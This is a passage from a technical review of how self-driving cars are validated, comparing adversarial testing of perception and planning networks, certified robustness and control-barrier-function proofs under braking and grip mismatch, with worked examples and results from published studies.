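Monotonicity is the most restrictive condition for driving. It holds for grip and visibility in the braking example but not for the arrival time of a car crossing the ego car's path, which may cause a collision if it arrives a second early but will already have passed if it arrives three seconds early. Even the car-following test is, in the researchers' words, "close to being orthogonal monotonic", so the theorem does not strictly cover it. They suggest training a network to map other problems into a space where the condition holds,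 but leave that to future work.

The rectangles also become less useful as the number of random inputs rises. If two situations are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the inputs within each are also independent, the chance that the first is milder in every respect halves with each additional input. It is about one in 33,000 for the 15 inputs of the car-following test and practically zero for the more than 400 inputs of the highway simulation. Safe runs drawn from ordinary traffic in that simulation would therefore show almost no other situations to be safe, and the upper bound would be valid but close to 1.

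## The case for adversarial testing: searching for inputs that cause failure

Sampling depends on a distribution over traffic situations and can miss an entire kind of failure. Adversarial testing doesn't need that distribution. It uses an optimiser, a program that adjusts an input step by step to raise or lower a score, to search for a single case in which the car fails, however rare.

The main argument for adversarial testing is that a system can perform well on average and still have failures that an optimiser finds quickly. Prebet and colleagues, for example, used a systematic search to find crashes that had not occurred in 1,000 ordinary runs. Each failure also gives engineers a specific fault to repair. An estimate of three crashes per 1,000 miles shows that a car is not ready, but it doesn't identify the cause. With a recording of one crash, engineers can replay it, find the component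 that failed first, change it, and rerun the same case on every later version of the software.

The case for adversarial testing is strongest where someone may cause a failure on purpose, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign, because the rarity of such stickers in ordinary traffic doesn't protect against a deliberate attack.

### Small changes to an image

The tester first decides which changes to the image to allow. These make up the perturbation set, and a common choice is

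P = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε},

where δ is the change and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each with 256 levels. With ε = 8/255, every value may move by up to 8 levels, which is hard to see.

The tester then chooses a function L that is large when the network does badly, and looks for the δ in P that makes L(z + δ) as large as possible, where z is the original image. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

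δ ← Π_P[δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(z + δ))].

The gradient ∇_δ L shows, for each value in the image, whether raising it would increase or decrease L. The calculation is much the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same small step α. The projection Π_P then moves any value past the limit back to it. With α = 2/255 and a limit of ε = 8/255, a value can reach the limit in four steps, and later steps correct values that moved the wrong way.

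Small changes chosen to cause failure do much more damage than random noise because their effects add up. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If the tester raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every other value by the same amount, the score rises by 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less. Networks are not linear, but over such small changes they are often close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

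*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) applied this search to four recent planners that score a fixed list of candidate paths and output the one with the highest score. The attack changed only the front camera's image, by at most 8 levels per pixel value, in 20 steps that took one or two seconds on a single graphics card. The planners then chose a path that led to an at-fault collision in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenes, depending on the planner. Two of the four have a separate output that predicts collisions for each path, but it did not protect them, probably because it relies on the same altered image. None of the four checks the chosen path against the positions of obstacles before returning it.

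These figures describe single planning decisions, because the tests used NAVSIM, where the recorded traffic does not react to the car. They also assume an attacker who knows the network's weights, which a manufacturer testing its own car would know but a criminal probably would not.

*UniAda* (2026) looks for one perturbation that works on every image instead of a new one for each. In tests on three end-to-end driving models, it increased the steering error by 2.9° to 8.6° more than its closest competitor. Whether a steering error causes a crash depends on how long it lasts and what is beside the car.

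### Searching over traffic

A tester can try to falsify a requirement by varying the weather, the road and the behaviour of other road users instead of pixels. Most traffic simulators provide no gradient, so the optimiser has to rely on the score of each run, and a score of only "pass" or "fail" gives little information about where to search next.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) solves this with signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and it assigns each run a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. (Researchers call this number robustness, but it is unrelated to perturbation robustness.) For the braking car, the requirement is that the gap is always at least 5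 m, and the number is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5).

Suppose the car brakes fully as soon as it sees the obstacle. If it sees the obstacle at 50 m and can brake at 6 m/s², ρ is 11.7 m. If it sees the obstacle at 46 m and the road limits braking to 5 m/s², ρ is 1 m. Both runs pass, but the second has a much smaller margin, so the optimiser tries conditions similar to it. At 44 m with the same braking limit, ρ is −1 m, and the search has found a violation.

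Requirements can also cover the car's perception. One example in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) is that the car must classify a road user correctly within one second of their becoming visible to the lidar. The paper's method combines falsification with covering arrays, which are compact sets of tests that include every combination of values for each small group of settings.

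Searching over traffic and camera images together takes a lot of computation, and most perception errors are harmless. For example, a car that misses an obstacle at 60 m but detects it at 45 m can still stop in time. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) therefore splits the work between a falsifier for the whole system and an analyser for the network, and shows how the two can be combined to test an emergency braking system. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to pick the scenario that violates the requirement most, using prior knowledge to speed up learning.

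### Looking for the most likely failure

A falsifier can return a pedestrian who leaps into the road faster than any person could. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for the most likely failure. The problem is to

maximise p(a₁) · p(a₂) · … · p(a_T) subject to the run ending in a failure,

where aₜ is the set of disturbances at step t and p(aₜ) is their probability under a model of the surroundings. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrates the method on a prototype system that prevents aircraft from colliding. He also describes a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which could show whether a software update has introduced a new fault.

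*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at about 25 mph. The program controls the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the noise in the car's measurements of them, and it learns from a reward. A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. A run with a collision loses only log(1 + M) for each step before the collision, where M measures how far the disturbances are from their expected values under the model. A run that ends with the nearest pedestrian 2 m away therefore scores −12,000, while a collision after 50 steps with M = 3 scores about −69. The program first learns to cause a collision, and then to cause one with more ordinary behaviour.

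The car in this test used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that brakes only for pedestrians who are already in the road. The testing program used this rule to cause a collision with a pedestrian. Koren and colleagues chose a model they knew was unsafe to show that the method can expose bad driving. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator steps.

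"Most likely" here means most likely according to the model of the surroundings. That model assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course whatever the car does, which Koren and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The method also returns a scenario rather than a failure rate. In the earlier example, a car crashes in low sun (one run in 100,000) or on a slippery road after a late sighting (one in a million). Adaptive stress testing should return the low-sun crash, if the simulator includes low sun. It would not give the total failure rate of 11 in a million, and after finding the low-sun crash it would probably not search for the less likely one on the slippery road.

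*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) confirms that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, as well as crashes that no driver could have avoided, which give engineers nothing to repair. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced more varied failures.

### When the search finds nothing

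A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The optimiser may have stopped at a point that no small step improves, or the tester may have chosen a poor L or allowed too few steps. Bouzidi and colleagues found their method more effective than an earlier one that used the same update rule and ε but a different L. A developer who had tried only the earlier method would have overestimated how robust the planners were.

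Random runs without a crash support an upper bound on the crash rate, but a search that finds no failures does not, because its cases do not come from the distribution of ordinary traffic. Such a search can also be misleading. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many image-recognition defences that seemed to resist attack later failed against stronger attacks. Even the most successful of these defences at the time, adversarial training, gives no assurance about undiscovered adversarial examples; it adds the ones found so far to the training data.

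### Proving that no small change works

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that covers every perturbation in the set. Bound propagation is one way to get such a proof. It carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, like the first stage of the reachability analysis described earlier. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.3, and two ReLU neurons that compute z₁ − z₂ and z₁ + z₂. It outputs "obstacle" if the second neuron's value minus the first's is positive.

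If each input may change by 0.1, the first neuron lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0.6 and 1.0. The difference is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so no permitted change can make the network miss the obstacle. If each input may change by 0.2, the ranges widen to 0–0.6 and 0.4–1.2, and the lower bound on the difference falls to −0.2. The method then gives no certificate, although the network is still robust. The true minimum difference is 0.2, because the first neuron cannot be at its highest while the second is at its lowest.

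Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative, because they may fail to certify a robust network when their bounds are loose. Exact methods always give the right answer but take much longer. As of 2019, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons, and the layer-by-layer methods had not worked on networks big enough for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

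Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It builds a new classifier g from the original network f by adding random noise to the image many times and taking a vote:

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here N(0, σ²I) means independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every value in the image. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every perturbation whose L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below

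R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof asks which network with these probabilities would be easiest to fool. The answer is one that divides all images with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 99% of the noisy copies are on the correct side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. An attacker has to shift the image by that distance before half the copies land on the wrong side and the vote changes.

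With σ = 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B at most 0.01, the certified radius is

R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58.

The certified radius of 0.58 limits the L2 norm of the change to the whole image. Within it, an attacker could change a single value by 148 of the 255 levels, but a change spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image could be only 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015 per value, or about 0.4 of one grey level. Bouzidi and colleagues used perturbations of up to 8 levels per value, which on an image of this size could have an L2 norm of about 12, some 20 times the certified radius.

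More noise allows larger certified radii but hides the content of the image. The table gives ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

| Noise σ | Radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
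| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Cohen and colleagues also prove that their formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from the two probabilities alone, so certifying a larger one requires more information about the network. The region their formula certifies is always a ball, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes and several negative results about smoothing.

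Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99 requires the network to classify 688 noisy copies without a mistake. Certifying every frame at 20 frames a second would take nearly 14,000 passes through the network per second for each camera. The certificate covers only the label of an image, not the measured distance or the car's motion.

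### From a fooled detector to a traffic violation

A car can miss a sign in many frames and still stop for it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detection would make a car run the sign. They used five combinations of four detectors and three attacks, and printed full-size signs with the attack patterns. They filmed the signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector detected them at each distance. They then used those detection rates in a simulation of a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, with ten runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

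The detector missed the altered signs between 5% and 71% of the time, about 45% on average, but the car never ran one. The attacks worked best at distances that mattered less for stopping. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. Under one attack, the detector still recognized the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had stored the sign before the car had to brake.

This result is less general than it looks. Ten runs without a violation at a given combination and speed cannot rule out a violation rate of up to about 26%. When Wang, Luo and colleagues reduced the car's braking from 6 to 3.4 m/s², one of the same attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The simulation also dropped detections independently in each frame. At a 10% miss rate, the chance of missing six given frames in a row, enough for one of the trackers to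 lose the sign, is then about one in a million. Real misses probably cluster because successive frames look alike, so the simulation may have overstated the car's safety.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed attacks that took the whole car into account, including its stopping distance. These raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. For pedestrians, the existing attack, a pattern printed on a T-shirt, already led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and the improved version did so in 82%. The existing attack's collision rate was 0 to 20% at 25 mph, depending on the detector, and 60 to 100% at 35 mph, which fits the explanation that stopping distance decides the outcome.

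### Tests on commercial cars

Simulated cars use public detectors, while manufacturers keep theirs secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, examined how widely this holds. The researchers generated attacks on public detectors and tried them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported that they carried over to other detectors 51.6% of the time on average.

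Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, but this average understates the risk for that car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, kept it in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only when they drove past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If it has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten such moments, it succeeds in only 35% of approaches. But memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough. If the chance of a false detection is 10% at each of the ten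 moments, also independent, that attack succeeds in 65% of approaches.

The explanation fits the mathematics better than it fits the results from these four cars. The car with no memory for stop signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that two attacks fooled has one. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors may matter more.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign than it would on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues recorded what the car displayed to the driver, not whether it stopped.

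### Closed-loop tests of end-to-end drivers

An end-to-end driving system may have no separate sign detector or tracker to attack, so researchers disturb its inputs and watch how it drives. Sahu and colleagues tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, by disturbing only their camera input. Both combine cameras with lidar, but Interfuser also has a safety controller that limits the final commands. The table shows their driving scores out of 100 when the camera images were blurred, as they might be if sound waves disturbed the camera's stabiliser.

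| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring every 11th frame, or about two images per second at 20 frames a second, made Transfuser collide twice. Sahu and colleagues credit the safety controller for Interfuser's smaller losses. However, the controller also made Interfuser so cautious that, even without any disturbance, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

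Smaller differences in these results are unreliable. Under electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured stripes across the image, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, better than with clean images. Sahu and colleagues also trained a small network to detect disturbed images. It classified all 4,450 test images correctly, but these contained the same three types of disturbance as the training images, and none were designed to evade the detector.

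In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) made the traffic adversarial instead of tampering with the camera images. They ran each of more than 500 segments of real traffic twice, using a network to generate realistic camera images as the test car moved. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths. In the second, a prediction network proposed 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the program chose the one that best combined high probability, an early collision with the test car's path from the first run, and smooth motion.

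UniAD completed 86.7% of segments in ordinary traffic and 39.8% with the hostile vehicle. VAD's completion rate fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. Both runs used generated images, so the images alone cannot explain the drop, but they may have made it harder for the planners to avoid the vehicle. UniAD's object detection score fell from 37.9 on the original images to 18.5 on the generated ones.

The scoring rule favours paths that people might plausibly drive, but it does not require that the car could have avoided a collision. Geng and colleagues do not report how many of the collisions a better driver would have avoided. Until someone replays the collisions with such a driver, engineers cannot tell how many result from faults in UniAD and VAD that they could repair.

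## Whether a proof holds when the model of the car is wrong

A barrier proof applies to the equations of motion used to model the car. Advocates of testing object that tyres wear, brakes respond late and roads get wet, and that the proof covers these effects only if the equations include them. Advocates of proof reply that the equations need not be exact. If engineers can put a limit on the model mismatch, the difference between the modelled car and the real one, they can add it to the safety margin and prove the result for every car whose mismatch is within that limit. Both sides accept the logic of the proofs but disagree about whether anyone can know the limit for a real car, and whether the car can still drive usefully with the larger margin.

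### The braking example on a wet road

In the running example, the barrier h = d − 5 − v²/12 assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the edge of the certified set is a gap of 38.3 m. Suppose that the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s² (an illustrative figure). At the edge, the filter commands full braking, as the proof requires, but the car now needs 50 m to stop. It passes the 5 m mark at 11.5 m/s and hits the obstacle at

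√(20² − 2 × 4 × 38.3) ≈ 9.7 m/s,

or about 35 km/h. Every step of the proof was valid, but for a car with better grip.

Starting further back does not necessarily help. From the original gap of 50 m, with γ = 1 and a planner that is set to hold its speed, the filter first commands braking at 2.5 m/s², which the car can achieve on the wet road. After about 0.7 s the filter commands more than 4 m/s², which the car cannot achieve, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

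The limit comes from the tyres, and *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes it as a friction circle, meaning that a tyre's combined braking and cornering force cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ times the load on it. On a level road, the hardest possible braking is therefore about μ times gravity, so 6 m/s² needs a μ of about 0.6 and 4 m/s² a μ of about 0.4. Cornering uses some of the same force, so a car cornering at 3 m/s² on the wet road, where the limit is 4 m/s², has only √(4² − 3²) ≈ 2.6 m/s² left for braking.

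In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) restate the testers' objection as a rule that a guarantee proved for a model carries over to the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. These assumptions can fail even in a simulator, as Prebet and colleagues found when cars in highway-env moved differently from those in their model.

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and sorted them by hand. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the labels they assigned. Most of these concerned the form of the mathematics (35.5% of all labels), and fewer concerned whether the model matches the machine (14.3%). Less than 6% of labels concerned what brakes and motors can physically do.

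These figures cover the assumptions researchers write down, which may differ from the ones their proofs need. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many modelling and verification papers, and that some assumptions may be missing because of page limits. Still, the wet-road crash comes from a less common kind of assumption, about the brakes and the fidelity of the model.

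### Adding the error to the margin

The most direct reply is a robust barrier. Let the real acceleration be u + e, where u is the command and e is an error that never exceeds δ in either direction. Let s be the sensitivity of h to the command, meaning how much ḣ changes for each 1 m/s² of acceleration. The error can then reduce ḣ by at most sδ. If the filter requires

ḣ ≥ −γh + sδ

according to the model, the real car satisfies the ordinary barrier condition whatever the error does.

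This version keeps the car in the original safe set but can make it very cautious. A milder version, input-to-state safety, lets the car leave the set by a limited amount. It replaces sδ with s²/k, where k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Since s²/k − sδ is never below −kδ²/4, the real car satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh − kδ²/4, and a car that starts in the safe set never takes h below

−kδ²/(4γ).

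A smaller k gives a stronger guarantee but makes the car drive more cautiously. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a constant k often gives conservative results. The paper's tunable version varies k with h, so the filter is strictest when the car is close to danger.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tried this on a full-size heavy truck without its trailer. With a human steering, the truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s until that vehicle braked hard. To make every run identical, the researchers fed the truck a recording of the other vehicle's motion.

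An ordinary safety filter kept h above zero in simulation but consistently failed to on the road. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, so its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues set δ to 4.5 m/s² and tried nine settings of the robust filter, with three runs each. The table shows four of these settings, and in the last two, k shrinks as h falls.

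| Setting of k | Guaranteed minimum of h (m) | Lowest h measured (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.8 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| Constant, 4 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Varying, slower | −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Varying, faster | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero in every run. Alan and colleagues highlight the third row, where the filter added 4.7 m to a planned following distance of 25 m. This is good evidence that a robust filter can work on a real vehicle whose model has a large error.

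It is weaker evidence for the theorem. The barrier requires a distance of 2 m when both vehicles have stopped, so a guarantee of h ≥ −4.4 m would still allow the truck to stop 2.4 m inside the vehicle ahead. None of the nine guarantees rules out a collision. The truck was safe because it did much better than guaranteed. Also, δ came from runs with the ordinary filter, and a different filter issues different commands, which may produce larger errors.

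### When the brakes cannot supply the margin

The truck could compensate for late braking by asking for it earlier. A car that has lost grip can't compensate by asking for more. In the wet-road example, the error is 2 m/s² at full braking, so δ = 2. The robust condition then becomes

u ≤ −8 + 6h/v,

which at the edge of the safe set demands 8 m/s² from brakes that the software can command to give no more than 6. The filter has no solution just where the car most needs one.

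The designer has to shrink the safe set instead, by calculating the stopping distance from the weakest braking the car may encounter. The table shows the effect, using μ = 0.3 for snow, the value used in the low-friction tests of *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026).

| Braking assumed (m/s²) | Gap needed at 20 m/s (m) | Highest speed allowed at a 50 m gap (m/s) |
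|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38.3 | 23.2 |
| 4 (wet road) | 55.0 | 19.0 |
| 2.9 (snow) | 73.0 | 16.3 |

Proponents can prove safety under a very wide range of conditions, but the car must then allow for the worst of them on every journey. A car that always allows for snow, for example, needs nearly twice the gap even on a dry summer day.

### Learning the error from data

A worst-case limit treats the error as equally large everywhere. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to data and estimates the uncertainty at each point, can give a tighter limit where there are plenty of measurements. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, use one to learn Δ, the difference between the true ḣ and the ḣ that the model predicts. On the wet road at 20 m/s under full braking, the model predicts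 that h stays constant, but h actually falls by 6.7 m every second, so Δ is −6.7 m/s.

For any state and command, the process returns a best estimate m and a standard deviation σ. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the true error lies within βσ of the estimate. The filter then requires

ḣ (from the model) + m − βσ ≥ −γh.

The car can drive close to the edge of its safe set where data are plentiful, because σ is small there. When data are sparse, σ is large, and the filter either keeps the car farther from the edge or has no solution. The main result of Castañeda and colleagues is a set of conditions under which the filter has a solution at a given moment.

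The factor β can be very large. Its formula is

β² = 2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/p),

where N is the number of measurements, p the permitted probability of error, η a limit on how irregular Δ is, and κ a measure of how much the data can reveal about it. With 100 measurements and p = 0.05, β is about 364 even if η is zero and κ is 1. A σ of only 0.01 m/s would then require a margin of 3.6 m/s. A designer who used two standard deviations instead would get a much less cautious car, but the theorem would no longer apply.

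The theorem also requires bounded measurement noise and a value for η, which the data alone do not give. Castañeda and colleagues also assume that a barrier designed for the model is valid for the real car, and they put no limit on the control. These assumptions exclude the wet-road case. If a filter's safe set includes states from which the car can't stop, the filter can't guarantee safety even with a perfect estimate of the error.

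Dry-road data are also a problem because the same gap, speed and command produce zero error on a dry road and a large error on a wet one. The error therefore can't be learned as a function of those three quantities alone. Friction would have to be an input too, and the car would have to measure or estimate it.

Two related papers apply the approach in cases where its assumptions are met. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) uses the learned model's uncertainty to derive a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, with a jet engine as the example. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) simulates cruise control when the speed of the car ahead is uncertain. The car came closer than the safe distance with the ordinary filter, but not with the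 filter that used a learned 95% bound.

### Adapting while driving

A car could also update its model as it drives, as in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025). It would then need large gaps only on slippery roads, but it would have to detect that a road is slippery in time to widen the gap.

*Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a highway where the friction suddenly drops. The car updates its estimate of the friction coefficient μ only after it has entered the slippery stretch. If an obstacle lies on or beyond that stretch, a stopping plan that was valid on the dry road may end in a collision.

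In the running example, even a fast estimate of grip may help little. Suppose the road is dry until the gap is 38.3 m and wet from there on, and the car detects the change instantly and exactly. At 20 m/s it needs a gap of 55 m on the wet road, so it detects the change 16.7 m too late and still hits the obstacle at 9.7 m/s. To avoid this, the car needs either a forecast of the grip ahead or to assume poor grip until it has evidence of better. Gentle driving provides little such evidence, because a car braking at 2 m/s² slows down equally well on both surfaces.

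### A learned filter on a simulated racing car

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-written model with a learned one in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*. They train a neural ODE to predict the car's motion, a second network to imitate an expert planner, and a third as the barrier. Their filter treats the current command as part of the state and sets the command's rate of change, so it can handle a car whose motion is not linear in the command, as happens when tyres approach their grip limit.

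Vamsi and colleagues train the barrier on states labelled as safe or unsafe. To label a state, they simulate 22 emergency manoeuvres from it, using the learned dynamics and the limits of the steering and motor. Eighteen combine one of three levels of braking with one of six ways of steering, and four are swerves at full throttle. A state counts as safe if at least one manoeuvre keeps the car clear for 1.5 s. Otherwise it counts as unsafe, even if the car is not yet touching anything.

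In a comparison of the two kinds of label on 12,000 states around an obstacle, 2.6% of the states where the car was not touching the obstacle were unsafe because no manoeuvre could prevent a collision. The share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. However, the labels depend on the accuracy of the learned dynamics. If the real road has less grip than the simulated one, an emergency manoeuvre that succeeds in simulation can fail on the road.

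The filter also never exceeds the limits of the brakes, motor and steering, but it can violate the barrier conditions at a penalty. In the earlier example of a vehicle that stops 35 m ahead, where the barrier requires braking at 7 m/s², such a filter would command 6 m/s² and record the shortfall. Vamsi and colleagues prove that their optimisation always has a solution and never commands more than the car's limits allow. It had a solution at all 74,590 control steps they recorded. However, the proof does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

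They then tested the filter on a simulated small-scale racing car on a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. They used two speeds and 200 layouts kept out of training and tuning. For comparison, they added an analytical barrier filter to the same planner, which samples 50 possible command sequences at each step. That filter uses a kinematic model, which ignores tyre forces and so assumes the car goes where its wheels point. They counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

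| Speed (m/s) | Controller | Reached the goal | Unsafe | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 | Planner with analytical filter | 122 | 58 | 20 |
| 3.5 | Planner with learned filter | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 | Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 | Planner with analytical filter | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| 4.0 | Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |

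The analytical filter has a safety proof for the kinematic car, but adding it to the planner raised the number of unsafe runs at 4.0 m/s from 12 to 70. This is strong evidence for the case for empirical testing. Vamsi and colleagues did not test an analytical filter with an accurate tyre model or a robust margin, so the comparison is evidence against using the wrong model, not against hand-written barriers in general.

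The learned filter's improvement over the planner at 4.0 m/s is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). However, by the 3/n rule, zero unsafe runs in 200 is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% at 95% confidence. At 3.5 m/s the planner alone had only one unsafe run, so there was little to improve. The filter also made the car stall more often at both speeds. On a racetrack, stalling is usually safer than crashing, but that isn't always true on a highway.

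### Less grip than the networks learned

All three networks learned from a car with a μ of 1.0. To test mismatch, Vamsi and colleagues lowered the friction without retraining the networks and ran 16 of the layouts at 4.0 m/s. With μ at 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe in three runs and the filtered planner in none. With μ at 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe in seven runs and the filtered planner in one. This 30% loss of grip is close to the one-third loss in the wet-road example.

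The filter evidently tolerates some mismatch, but 16 runs are too few to show how much. One failure in 16 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and the difference from the planner's results without the filter could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The filter's state safety is approximate even when the model of the car is correct, because the barrier network learned from samples and the filter may relax the barrier conditions. To allow for the network's errors, Vamsi and colleagues require the barrier value h to be at least 0.2 instead of 0. With that margin, the network classified no unsafe state in their test data as safe, whereas without it the network classified 1.7% of unsafe states around obstacles as safe.

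They prove a limit on how far the filter's command can be from the one that the true dynamics, controller and barrier would give. But the limit applies to a single step of a simpler filter with one constraint, and calculating it requires the largest error that each network makes anywhere in its operating range. For the learned dynamics, they instead report a median error of 8.5 cm in predicted position after one second and a 95th-percentile error of 14.1 cm, neither of which can be used in a worst-case theorem.

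The method also fails at a higher speed of 6 m/s. The front tyres reach the limit beyond which more steering no longer produces more turning, and the filter steers the car into the wall. In the successful tests, the planner's commands required more than 90% of the available grip on only 4 to 5% of steps. Vamsi and colleagues list the friction limit and the transfer to real hardware as open problems.

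### What would settle the question

Simulations at the limit of grip can only partly test the proponents' reply, because they replace the real car with another model. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026), the controller and the simulated car use the same tyre model, so there is no mismatch. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* provides a harder test. Its controller uses a linear model of tyre force, while the simulator uses a more realistic formula and covers four vehicles, from a compact car to an SUV, on dry roads and snow.

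Tests of full-size cars braking and swerving at the limit of grip on dry, wet and snowy surfaces would be more convincing. Engineers would have to state the error limit δ before the test, then measure how often the real acceleration differs from the prediction by more than δ and whether h stays above zero with the filter active. Alan and colleagues measured both on their truck, but they set δ after seeing the errors, which came from slow brakes rather than a loss of grip.

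Such a trial would need about 3,000 emergency stops, with the error never exceeding δ, to show with 95% confidence that the error exceeds δ in fewer than one stop in 1,000. The result would apply only to conditions like those of the test. The guarantee for the real car would then be probabilistic, even though the proof is exact. The engineers should also report how far behind other vehicles their δ requires the car to stay, because a δ large enough to cover snow could hold in every stop and still make the car too cautious for ordinary traffic.

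## Whether a guarantee can cover cameras and lidar

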